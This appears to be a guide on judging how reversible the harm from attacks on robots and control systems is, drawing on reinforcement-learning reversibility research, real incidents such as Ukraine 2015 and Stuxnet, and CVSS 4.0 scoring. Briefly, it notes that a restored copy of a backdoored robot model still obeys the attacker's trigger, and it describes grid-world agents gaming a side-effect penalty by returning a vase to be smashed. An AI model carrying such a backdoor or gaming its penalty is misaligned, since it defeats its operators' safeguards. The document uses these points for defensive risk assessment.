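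The time limit should match how long people can manage without what they lost. In the earlier example of the stopped pumps, this was 12 hours, because that was how long the stored water would last. The cost limit should be what the victim could pay. A specialist laboratory might recover a small clinic's files for $30,000, but that doesn't help if the clinic can afford only $5,000.

A rating should give the share of the harm that can be undone separately for each kind of loss. Suppose a power cut affects 10,000 homes, and someone who depends on a ventilator in one of them dies. Engineers can restore power to every home, but the death can't be undone. A single average across the homes would be 99.99%, and readers couldn't tell from it that someone had died.

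### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for what it does. Researchers in this field have defined reversibility mathematically so that agents can avoid needless permanent damage. They describe the world as a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of boxes in a warehouse, and actions that change one state into another.

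Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action *a* in state *s* as follows:

*φ*ₖ(*s*, *a*) = the highest probability, over all possible ways of acting afterward, of returning to *s* within *K* steps

A value of 1 means that the agent can certainly return within *K* steps, and 0 means that it can't. In one of the paper's examples, from the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban, a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo, so it is irreversible within ten steps but fully reversible within 20. *K* corresponds to the time limit in the power-cut example.

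Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a measure that gives less credit for slower returns. If an agent in state *x* needs *N* steps to reach state *y*, the reachability of *y* is:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of *γ*^*N*, over all possible ways of acting

The discount factor *γ* is at most 1. At 0.99, a state 17 steps away has a reachability of about 0.84. At 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and *R* is the chance of ever reaching the state.

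The obvious way to penalize an agent for irreversible damage is to use 1 − *R*, where *y* is the original state. However, this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the next 99. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = the average, over all states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

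The baseline is the state used for comparison. If everything else is ignored, a room with two vases, A and B, has four possible states: both intact, only A broken, only B broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks A, it can reach only two, so with *γ* = 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 0.75.

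The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one halves the number of reachable states and adds a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the other 99 adds less than 0.5 in total. An agent can use the penalty to determine which of two actions makes more states unreachable, but a penalty of 0.5 does not mean that half of the possible damage has been done.

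The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested simple agents in small grid worlds. In one, a sushi restaurant, using the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt, because a customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another, the agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and the discount factor was below 1, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

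An assessor also has to choose a baseline for measuring what the attack did. The right one is what would have happened without the attack, rather than the state before it. If an attack spoils a batch of vaccine that would have expired the next day, the loss is only the doses that nurses would have given on that last day. Using the state before the attack as the baseline would count the whole batch as lost.

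### Learning what can't be undone

Calculating reachability exactly is impractical outside small grid worlds, so Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to estimate reversibility from experience. They gave it pairs of observations in random order and had it predict which came first. If intact vases always come before broken ones, the model predicts the order with high confidence, and they treat the change as irreversible. If two states often occur in either order, the agent can probably move between them.

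A filter can use estimates of how reversible each action is to reject an agent's least reversible actions. In a standard test, a program has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. With the filter, a program that otherwise moved at random could apparently keep the pole up indefinitely, in runs of up to 50,000 steps. Two conventionally trained programs reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent with the filter learned to cross a garden without ever stepping on the grass during training.

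The garden filter first learned from recordings of a program wandering at random, which presumably spoiled a lot of grass, but nobody can collect examples of severed fingers that way. The method's estimate is also undefined for two states that never occur in the same run, and an attack may put a machine in a state it has never been in before. A trained model would still produce a number for that state, but an assessor would have little reason to trust it.

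An agent's habits can also mislead the model. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the model may predict that the agent can't go back. Training on agents whose behavior changes and is partly random reduces this problem. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the model also covers only a short period, so it can miss a long route back, and that it uses one cutoff for every situation. The paper adds an explicit rollback step. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to check whether the agent is in a state it can't leave without human help.

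These methods can help a robot avoid permanent damage during ordinary work. They don't yet provide a way to rate an attack.

### Why an earlier state can still leave harm

A model's state includes only what its designers decided to record. If the state records only whether a vase is on the table, replacing a smashed heirloom with a new vase restores the earlier state, but the owner has still lost the heirloom.

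The model also leaves out harm that occurs before the earlier state is restored. The 17 moves in Sokoban take only time, but in a hospital, a patient may die before the lights come back on. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts only the time needed to return to a state, not other losses along the way, and that it treats all states as equally valuable. They suggest giving some states more weight, but somebody would still have to decide how much a working elevator matters compared with a working ventilator.

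Both definitions also assume the best possible response, whereas a real repair crew may lack a part, misdiagnose the fault or be asleep when it happens. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define reversibility for an agent that follows a fixed way of acting. This is closer to what an assessor needs to know, which is how much this crew could restore with its actual tools and spares. An attacker may also obstruct the repair, a problem crews don't face after an accident.

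Harm can also be undone without restoring the exact original state. A healed arm bone has a slightly different shape, and a repaired robot contains new parts. If the person can use the arm as before and the robot works, the remaining differences may not matter.

### Physical and digital harm

It's tempting to assume that physical harm is permanent and that digital harm can be fixed by restoring a file. Both assumptions often fail.

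| Harm | What someone can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| An attack halts a conveyor | Its movement, often within minutes | Production during the stop, and any food that spoiled |
| An attacker leaks a medical record | Nothing needs restoring, since the clinic still has the file | The patient's privacy |
| An attacker deletes data that have a backup | Everything up to the last backup, often within hours | Work done since then, and time |
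| An attacker deletes data that have no backup | Perhaps some of it, from paper records or a recovery laboratory | The rest |
| A robot severs a finger | Some function, if surgeons can reattach it or fit a prosthesis | Usually some feeling, strength or movement |

Physical effects can be easier to undo than digital ones. Restarting a stopped conveyor may take one button, but no technician can make everyone who read a leaked medical record forget its contents. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, whereas nobody can change a past diagnosis. Backups also matter, because the same attack deleting the same file could make one victim lose an afternoon and another lose ten years of research. If a backup runs every midnight and survives the attack, a deletion at 6 p.m. destroys at most 18 hours of work.

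Physical injuries differ just as much. In 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger, an injury that can normally heal. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that he returned the next day with the finger in a cast and finished the tournament. In March 2021, a worker at a robotic welding station lost his left index finger, which can't grow back (The Machine Record, *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture*).

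Reversible harm can lead to irreversible harm. A pharmacist can restore a deleted allergy warning in seconds, but that won't help a patient who has already died from a reaction to the drug. The assessor should therefore ask whether an intact copy, a spare part or the body's own healing could undo the harm before it leads to something worse.

### What recovery took in three real cases

The best evidence on recovery comes from attacks on conventional control systems. Although none of the following cases was an attack on an AI model, they are useful because a breaker or turbine that receives a harmful command needs the same repair regardless of what sent the command.

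On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian power companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US agency CISA, they also wiped computers and corrupted the software on substation devices, probably to slow the repair. The attack forced operators to switch to manual control, according to SANS, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among electricity companies.

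The outage lasted less than ten hours (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, 2016), so customers lost less than 2.25 million customer-hours of electricity. But all three companies were still operating under constraints two months later, when ICS-CERT (2016) issued the original version of the US alert on February 25. Customers had their electricity back long before the companies had fully working control systems, so a single recovery time would be wrong for either the customers or the companies.

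Operators can restore power by closing a breaker, but an attack on a power system can also destroy equipment, which then has to be replaced. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator in a simulated cyberattack.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, shows that the judgment depends on whether the assessor looks at individual machines or the whole plant. It changed the speed of motors and appears to have targeted the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed, 8,692.

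The broken centrifuges were probably beyond repair, but the plant's designers had planned for quick replacement because up to 10% broke each year anyway. Production of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges should have achieved. Stuxnet probably caused the breakages, but this is unproven because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet targeted. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. The case is therefore stronger evidence that spare machines make a plant resilient than it is of how much damage Stuxnet caused.

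A later blackout at Natanz shows how a brief outage can cause lasting damage. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright suspected that the sudden loss of power had destroyed some centrifuges, because operators need to slow them down gradually. Even if engineers restore the power quickly, they can't repair a rotor that has shaken itself apart.

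The most recent case is the coordinated attack on Polish energy sites on December 29, 2025. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged controllers and cut off the grid operators' remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. SecurityWeek reported that some of the control devices were permanently damaged, so none of those devices can be restored, even though customers lost no power.

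The attackers also targeted a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks, describes the aim as the "irreversible destruction of data." Security software blocked the deletion, but intruders had already stolen sensitive information from the plant, and that information could not be made secret again.

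The attackers struck a second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, at about 7:00 that morning. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began recovery work at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customers lost heat or electricity. Staff reset the locked controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

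The reset shortened the outage but permanently erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had damaged another controller so badly that it never restarted. With so little evidence left, investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. Until then, the plant could not be sure it had closed the right security gap. A quick return to service can therefore make the next attack harder to prevent. When there is time, staff should copy the logs before resetting a machine, but a hospital or heating plant may reasonably decide not to wait.

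A backup is also useful only if it predates the tampering. The attackers had been in the second plant's network since about December 18, so they might have altered the controllers' programs well before they stopped the turbine, but the backups worked. If an attacker backdoors a robot's model, every copy made afterward contains the backdoor. Restoring one of those copies could have the robot working again within minutes but still responding to the attacker's trigger.

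## Deciding how much weight irreversibility should carry

Suppose one attack on a factory's robots would break a finger on each of 60 workers, all of whom would recover, while another would sever one worker's finger. An assessor who knows which injuries will heal still has to decide which attack is worse. There are four main positions on how much permanence should matter.

| Position | What the assessor does | Result for the two attacks |
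|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss | Measures how much people lose and for how long | The 60 broken fingers are slightly worse |
| Multiplier | Measures the loss, then multiplies it if it is permanent | The severed finger is worse if the multiplier is above about 1.15 |
| Threshold | Applies stricter rules to any attack that can cause serious permanent harm | Only the severed finger triggers them |
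| Option value | Asks what the owner could learn by waiting before using the robots | No ranking, but possibly a reason to delay |

### Permanence as part of the loss

The simplest position is that permanent harm is worse because it lasts longer, so a good measure of the loss already accounts for permanence. Suppose a broken finger takes away half the use of a hand for eight weeks, which is equivalent to four weeks without the hand. A severed finger takes away a tenth of the hand's use for the remaining 40 years of the worker's life, which is equivalent to 208 weeks without it. The severed finger is then 52 times as bad as the broken one, without any special rule for irreversible harm. Sixty broken fingers add up to 240 weeks, so they are slightly worse than one severed finger.

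These weights are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If losing a finger takes away a fifth of the hand's use, the loss doubles to 416 weeks and the severed finger becomes the worse outcome.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) shows why the word "irreversible" can't justify extra weight by itself: "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." Someone who plays tennis instead of working can never get the afternoon back. A lost finger differs from a lost afternoon in how much the person loses and for how long.

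This position works only if the severity scale accounts for how long the harm lasts. The scale in ISO 26262, the car safety standard, mostly does not, so assessors using it have to record separately whether the harm is permanent.

Some losses may also differ in kind. Many people would say that going without a hand, for any number of weeks, is never as bad as dying. Sunstein's first conception of irreversibility concerns keeping options open. The second, from environmental ethics, concerns losses that are "qualitatively distinctive," such as the extinction of a species. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) discusses both conceptions in relation to medicine and public health, where the losses are closer to those a robot can cause.

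That is a good reason to report a death separately from the total, but it doesn't determine a multiplier. Sunstein says that distinctive losses are not infinitely valuable, and that the second conception doesn't imply any particular policy.

### What a multiplier counts twice

ISO 13849-1 separates injuries that normally heal (S1) from permanent injuries and death (S2). Suppose a company gives each S1 injury 1 point and each S2 injury 10 points, then doubles the points for irreversible harm. (The points are the company's own, because the standard has none.)

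| Result of the attack | Points from the class | Points after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 broken fingers | 15 | 15 |
| One severed finger | 10 | 20 |
| One death | 10 | 20 |

The doubling moves the severed finger above the 15 broken ones, although the assessor has learned nothing new about either attack. The severed finger was in S2 only because it is permanent, so the company has counted its permanence twice. The multiplier has the same effect as giving every S2 injury 20 points, so if the company thinks 10 are too few, it should raise the number openly. The multiplier also fails to separate a severed finger from a death, the most important distinction for this scale to make.

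The same mistake is possible in systems that don't use points. ISO 13849-1 sets how reliable a safety control must be, on a scale from a to e, based on the injury class, exposure, and the chance of avoiding the harm. Moving from S1 to S2 raises the requirement by two levels, so a company that adds another level for irreversibility counts it twice.

Other scales have a similar problem. Classes 3 and 4 of IEC 62061 already cover permanent injuries, and the top category of the US military standard includes irreversible environmental damage. Both scales also use ranks rather than amounts, so doubling a class is meaningless. Class 3 of IEC 62061, for example, would become 6 on a scale that stops at 4.

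Multiplying the severity score of permanent injuries is easier to defend on a scale that ignores permanence, such as ISO 26262. Even then, a single multiplier would raise the scores for a small scar and a lost finger by the same proportion, so it's better to estimate how long each injury lasts and what it prevents the person from doing.

### A threshold for stricter rules

Environmental law often uses irreversibility as a trigger. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage," the Rio Declaration of 1992 does not allow governments to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). Other triggers have milder consequences. Sunstein cites a US law that only requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that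 a project would involve.

A threshold is useful when the numbers are poor. An assessor may not know whether someone would lose 100 or 400 weeks of hand use, but can be sure that a severed finger won't grow back. For any attack that could cause an irreversible injury, a company could require a second reviewer, a test with an instrumented dummy or a speed limit enforced by separate hardware. None of these requirements changes the severity class, so irreversibility isn't counted twice.

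The "or" in the Rio wording is a problem because it lets trivial permanent damage qualify. A robot vacuum that scratches a table leg has done irreversible damage, but nobody would hold up its sale for that reason. A sensible threshold for machines therefore requires harm that is both serious and permanent.

A strict test of permanence can also leave out too much. It would exclude nerve damage that takes five years to heal but include the loss of a fingertip. In discussing climate change, Sunstein groups irreversible results with those that are "difficult and expensive to reverse." A company could similarly apply its stricter rules to any serious harm that nobody can repair within a year.

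### The UN, EU and OpenAI criteria

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) include irreversibility in severity. The commentary on Principle 14 defines the severity of harm to people's rights by its "scale, scope and irremediable character," meaning how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far they can be restored to a situation equivalent to the one before the harm. Under the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles, compensation matters only where it can bring about that restoration.

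Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. After an attack on a robot, the company would deal with a severed finger, which surgeons can reattach only within hours, before a wrecked motor that will be no worse next week.

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act (2024) makes reversibility one of 11 criteria that the European Commission has to consider when adding uses of AI to one of the law's lists of high-risk systems. The Commission can add a use if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The criteria include whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the available technical solutions, how autonomous the system is, how intense the harm could be and what benefits the system offers.

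Under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, which largely settles the question for machines that can injure people. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss injuries because they heal. But neither a bruise nor a death counts as easily reversible, so the Commission has to use the criterion on intensity to tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses irreversibility as an entry test. The company tracks a dangerous capability most closely, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk meets all five of its criteria:

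- plausible, meaning that someone can identify how AI would cause the harm
- measurable
- severe, meaning that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars
- new, compared with what people could do with existing tools
- "instantaneous or irremediable"

The last criterion covers harms that people feel immediately or that become inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a week and cost $300 billion would meet it even if engineers later restored all the power, because the harm is immediate.

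Irreversibility has almost opposite effects in OpenAI's framework and in the Rio Declaration. In the Declaration, it extends precaution to more risks, even when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's criteria exclude a slow, repairable harm from the closely tracked group, however large it is, though the company may still study it as a "research category."

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly accepts this reasoning, since society can often cope with harms it can address after they start. But he argues that people might be unable to stop or undo AI persuasion once it began, and this test was the only technical reason he could find for leaving persuasion out. The objection also applies to machines. Before a company excludes a risk because the harm is repairable, it should have evidence that the repair works, such as a tested backup or a spare part in stock.

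OpenAI's criteria may change. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. Axios described the revision as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

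A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and its definition of risk doesn't mention reversibility. An attack on one robot arm would fall far below the threshold in either document, so neither helps much in rating a permanent injury such as a severed finger.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a different reason to be careful about irreversible decisions, which is that people can't revise them when they learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wild land whose future value is uncertain. A developer who leaves the land wild can still build on it once the facts are known, but one who builds now can't restore the wilderness after learning that it was worth more.

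A plan for a highway around Paris that threatened public forests led to a similar result. Henry (1974) proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

For example, the argument applies to a machine that yields a benefit of 10 per period for two periods but has a 15% chance of a flaw that costs 40 per period. By the end of period one, the owner will know whether the flaw exists, either from using the machine or from testing it while waiting. If the flaw is confirmed, the owner withdraws the machine or never deploys it.

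| | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Period one | 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 4 | 0 |
| Period two, if withdrawal ends the harm | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 |
| **Total, if withdrawal ends the harm** | **12.5** | **8.5** |
| Period two, if the cost recurs despite withdrawal | 8.5 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 | 8.5 |
| **Total, if the cost recurs** | **6.5** | **8.5** |

With reversible harm, the owner should deploy now and withdraw the machine if necessary. Waiting is better by 2 if the cost recurs, as it would with an injury that keeps someone out of work. Sunstein calls the extra amount people should be willing to spend on precautions in such cases an "irreversibility premium." Here the owner should be willing to pay up to 2 for the chance to wait.

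(Withdrawing the machine in the second case gives up its benefit without stopping the cost. Even if the owner could keep a flawed machine running without causing any further harm, deploying now would be worth only 8.)

The calculation also shows how large a chance of a flaw the owner can accept. If that chance is *p*, the totals are:

Deploy now, harm ends with withdrawal: 20 − 50*p*

Deploy now, cost recurs: 20 − 90*p*

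Wait: 10 − 10*p*

Deploying now is better if *p* is below 25% when the harm is reversible, or below 12.5% when the loss recurs. The 15% in the example lies between these limits, so deploying now is better only if the harm is reversible.

A planner who ignores the chance to learn makes the mistake Henry described. Each period of use is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average, so starting now appears to be worth 8 and starting a period later only 4, and the planner deploys the machine at once. But learning raises the value of waiting from 4 to 8.5, because it lets the planner avoid a net loss of 30 in the 15% of cases where the machine is flawed. The difference of 4.5 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

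Investment studies often use another measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the net benefit of waiting when learning is possible (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In the example, this is 8.5 − 6.5 = 2. An assessor who reads that an option is "worth" a certain amount should check which of the two measures that amount refers to.

The case for waiting here depends on how much loss the owner could avoid by learning first, so the example doesn't show that permanence deserves extra weight of its own. If the flaw caused a loss of 80 in period one and none afterward, deploying now would also be worth 6.5, and the owner should again wait. Once the calculation includes the whole loss and the chance to learn, adding extra weight for irreversibility would again be double counting.

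Waiting is also worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to learn about the machine. An owner who just stores it for a year loses a year's benefit and knows no more than before. Suppose tests catch a share *q* of flaws, and the owner deploys any machine that passes. Waiting is then worth 4 + 4.5*q*, which is more than 6.5 only if the tests catch at least 56% of flaws.

If only real use can reveal the flaw, the owner could deploy a tenth of the machines first. Assuming this trial reveals as much as full deployment would, the plan is worth 0.1 × 6.5 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 8.3, almost as much as waiting for perfect tests. But a small trial is better at revealing accidental faults, such as a weak joint, than attacks, because an attacker may wait until thousands of machines are in use. A first year without incident is therefore weak evidence of security, and the owner has to learn from adversarial tests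 instead.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility favors waiting more widely than economists had generally recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another. A hospital with too few ventilators this month is in roughly that position, because a safer ventilator next month won't help the patients who need one now.

This argument favors learning before deploying a new robot, because deployment is the step that may be irreversible. In climate policy, the same reasoning supports early action. Sunstein describes the usual attitude of people who emphasize irreversibility as "act, then learn," because cutting emissions early keeps choices open.

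Option value, the benefit of waiting to learn more before committing, belongs in the last step of the assessment, deciding when to use a machine. It depends on how likely a flaw is and what tests can reveal, but a crushed hand is equally severe whether or not anyone could have discovered the danger beforehand.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later, but objects to treating irreversibility as though it were found on only one side of a decision. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, that is also an irreversible loss, because the oil won't be available when it otherwise would have been. The OECD similarly points out that money spent on precautions may be impossible to recover if it goes to equipment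 with only one use.

The objection is much stronger when the delayed machine saves lives. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 operations a year, and 20 patients die without a surgical robot but only 12 with one. Each year there is also a 5% chance that an attack on the robot kills 30 patients, which adds 1.5 expected deaths. Disconnecting the robot from the network would cut the chance of an attack to 0.5%, but one more patient would die each year because surgeons would lose remote help.

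| | Deaths in ordinary operations | Expected deaths from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Robot on the network | 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Robot off the network | 13 | 0.15 | 13.15 |

Expected deaths are 20 without the robot on the network and 13.5 with it. Deaths from attacks are irreversible, but so are the deaths the robot would prevent. If an assessor multiplies every death by ten to account for this, the totals become 200 and 135, and the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying only the deaths from attacks raises the total with the robot to 27 while the total without it stays at 20, so withholding the robot seems safer.

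A hospital may feel more responsible for deaths caused by a machine it installed than for deaths it failed to prevent. That is a serious moral argument, but it is about responsibility rather than irreversibility, and it would apply equally to injuries that heal.

However, the risks on the two sides are not always comparable. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that if saving energy can replace some offshore drilling, the choice is between a risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm and no appreciable risk. Something similar is true of many machines. Slowing a warehouse robot near people may add a few seconds to each delivery, and the hospital's best choice was to keep the robot and disconnect it. The assessor should therefore look for a safeguard with few drawbacks before weighing the deaths from using a machine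 against those from withholding it.

The other major objection is that many reversible harms can outweigh one irreversible harm. With the weights used earlier, 10,000 broken fingers amount to 40,000 weeks without a hand, compared with 208 for one severed finger. A rule that always put irreversible harm first would still protect the one finger. Some critics of cost-benefit analysis reply that it is hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss. Sunstein answers that people do put prices on such losses, or at least on the risk of them. For example, someone who accepts higher pay to work with a dangerous saw is putting a price on that risk.

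A better reply is that the worker who loses a finger bears all 208 weeks alone, while each of the others loses only four. It's reasonable to consider a large loss to one person worse than the same total spread over many people. But the same argument applies to someone who lost 40% of the use of a hand for ten years and then recovered completely, since they would also lose 208 weeks, so it isn't really about irreversibility. The severity report should therefore give the largest loss to any one person beside the total, and list deaths and permanent injuries separately. A regulator can then openly give the deaths and permanent injuries more weight, without wondering whether the score already does.

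## Using published scoring systems

Security teams sort large numbers of flaws by score, so an assessor who has described the worst injury, its reach and its permanence in words may still need to give a score. The main published systems treat injury very differently, and most combine it with how easy the attack is.

### How CVSS 4.0 counts people

The most widely used system is CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale behind the Unitree scores. FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams, sets out the current rules in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more are critical.

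| Group of metrics | What it describes | Who usually fills it in | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker reaches the flaw, and what it does to computer systems | The supplier or a public database | Always counts |
| Threat | Whether anyone has published or used an exploit | The user | Can lower it |
| Environmental | The place where the system works, including whether people could get hurt | The user | Can raise or lower it |
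| Supplemental | Extra labels, such as Safety and Recovery | The supplier | None |

Five of the 11 metrics in the base group describe how difficult the attack is. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attack affects, called "subsequent systems". For a robot arm, the controller might be the vulnerable system, and a separate conveyor that the arm can jam would be a subsequent system.

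A person standing next to the arm also counts as a subsequent system, but only in the environmental group. In that group, the user can set the integrity or availability impact to Safety, a value above High. Safety applies when someone could predictably suffer a major injury or worse. FIRST bases this threshold on IEC 61508.

A CVSS base score does not account for injury, but it is often the only score available. The National Vulnerability Database supplies base metrics but no environmental ones. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users add the threat and environmental metrics themselves.

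### One robot flaw, with and without the Safety value

Suppose a warehouse robot arm obeys anyone on its local network, without a password. An attacker can choose its movements or shut it down, but can't read any data. The base metrics, in the standard notation, are:

`CVSS:4.0/AV:A/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

AV:A means the attacker must be nearby or on the same network. The next four values mean nothing else makes the attack harder. The arm's own system loses no confidentiality (VC:N) but has a high loss of integrity and availability (VI:H and VA:H). The last three values mean the attack does not affect other systems.

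CVSS 4.0 bases its scores on groups of similar severity rather than adding up points. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 such groups and had experts compare them. Each group has a top score, and the calculator subtracts a little for any combination milder than the worst in its group. Debian's *constants4.py* contains the table of top scores, and Debian's *cvss4.py*, a rewrite of Red Hat's calculator, contains the steps.

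Without the Safety value, the arm's group has a top score of 7.2. The worst combination in that group also leaks some data, which puts the arm one step out of eight toward a lower group that starts at 5.7. The calculator averages this deduction with three others, which are all zero here:

7.2 − (1.5 × 1/8) ÷ 4 = 7.15, which rounds to 7.2

If the user sets the integrity impact on subsequent systems to Safety, the arm moves to a group with a top score of 9.4. There are now two deductions, one for the missing data leak and one because the attack affects other systems less than the group's worst combination does:

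9.4 − (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 5/6) ÷ 5 = 9.25, which rounds to 9.3

The Safety value therefore raises the flaw's rating from high to critical. An assessor should still run both sets of values through the official calculator before publishing the scores, and label them as FIRST recommends, with CVSS-B for a base score and CVSS-BE for one that includes environmental metrics.

The same steps give the following scores if only the attacker's required position changes.

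| Where the attacker must be | No major injury possible | Major injury or death possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| On the same network or within Bluetooth range | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Touching the robot | 5.2 | 8.2 |

CVSS scores are labeled as severity, but they also reflect how easily an attacker can reach the machine, which is part of likelihood. A robot arm that could kill someone scores 8.2 if the attacker has to touch it, while one that can't seriously hurt anyone scores 8.8 if the attacker can reach it over the internet.

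The threat metric can cancel out the increase in score that comes from a risk of injury. If nobody has published or reported an exploit, the user can record that, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.2. The same arm without any risk of injury has a base score of 7.2, so a reader who sees only "7.2" can't tell whether there is a risk of injury.

The Safety value also has only one level, so a flaw that could break one worker's leg gets the same 9.3 as a flaw that could kill 20 people. FIRST doesn't define a "major" injury, so two careful assessors could disagree about a broken finger and give scores 2.1 points apart.

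### Success rates and safeguards in CVSS

Attacks on AI models often work only some of the time, and CVSS has no metric for a success rate. The closest metric is Attack Requirements, which covers attacks that may need several tries because the attacker doesn't fully control the conditions. Setting it to Present lowers the arm's scores from 7.2 to 6.1 and from 9.3 to 8.6. The reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or one time in 50.

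CVSS handles safeguards better, because the user can change the metric that a safeguard affects. If separate hardware keeps the arm too slow and weak to cause a major injury, the user can leave out the Safety value, and the score is 7.2 instead of 9.3. If the arm has only a filter that an attacker must bypass, the injury is still possible, so the user can keep the Safety value and raise Attack Complexity to High, which lowers the score to 8.6.

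### Labels that never change the number

Suppliers can choose to attach their own Safety label, which is either Present or Negligible. It uses the same injury threshold as the user's Safety value but doesn't affect the score. FIRST warns that a missing label doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. A Present label is most useful as a prompt for the user to check who could be within the machine's reach.

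The Recovery label describes how a system restores its services after an attack, and its values are Automatic, User and Irrecoverable. A robot that severs a finger and then restarts by itself would be rated Automatic, while a robot vacuum that never turns on again would be rated Irrecoverable, even if it hurt nobody.

Two other labels relate to an attack's reach. Automatable records whether attackers can reliably automate the attack against many targets, and Value Density records how many resources one attack gives them. These labels don't affect the score either, so a flaw that spreads from robot to robot can have the same score as one that doesn't.

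### The car dongle and the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

CVSS had no Safety value in 2018, when robot security specialists Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2018) explains why they thought robots needed one.

One of their examples is a dongle that plugs into a car and passes commands from a phone to the car's internal networks over Wi-Fi. Its default password is "password", and owners don't have to change it. An attacker could steal the car or make it crash. CVSS 3.0 adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for its impact:

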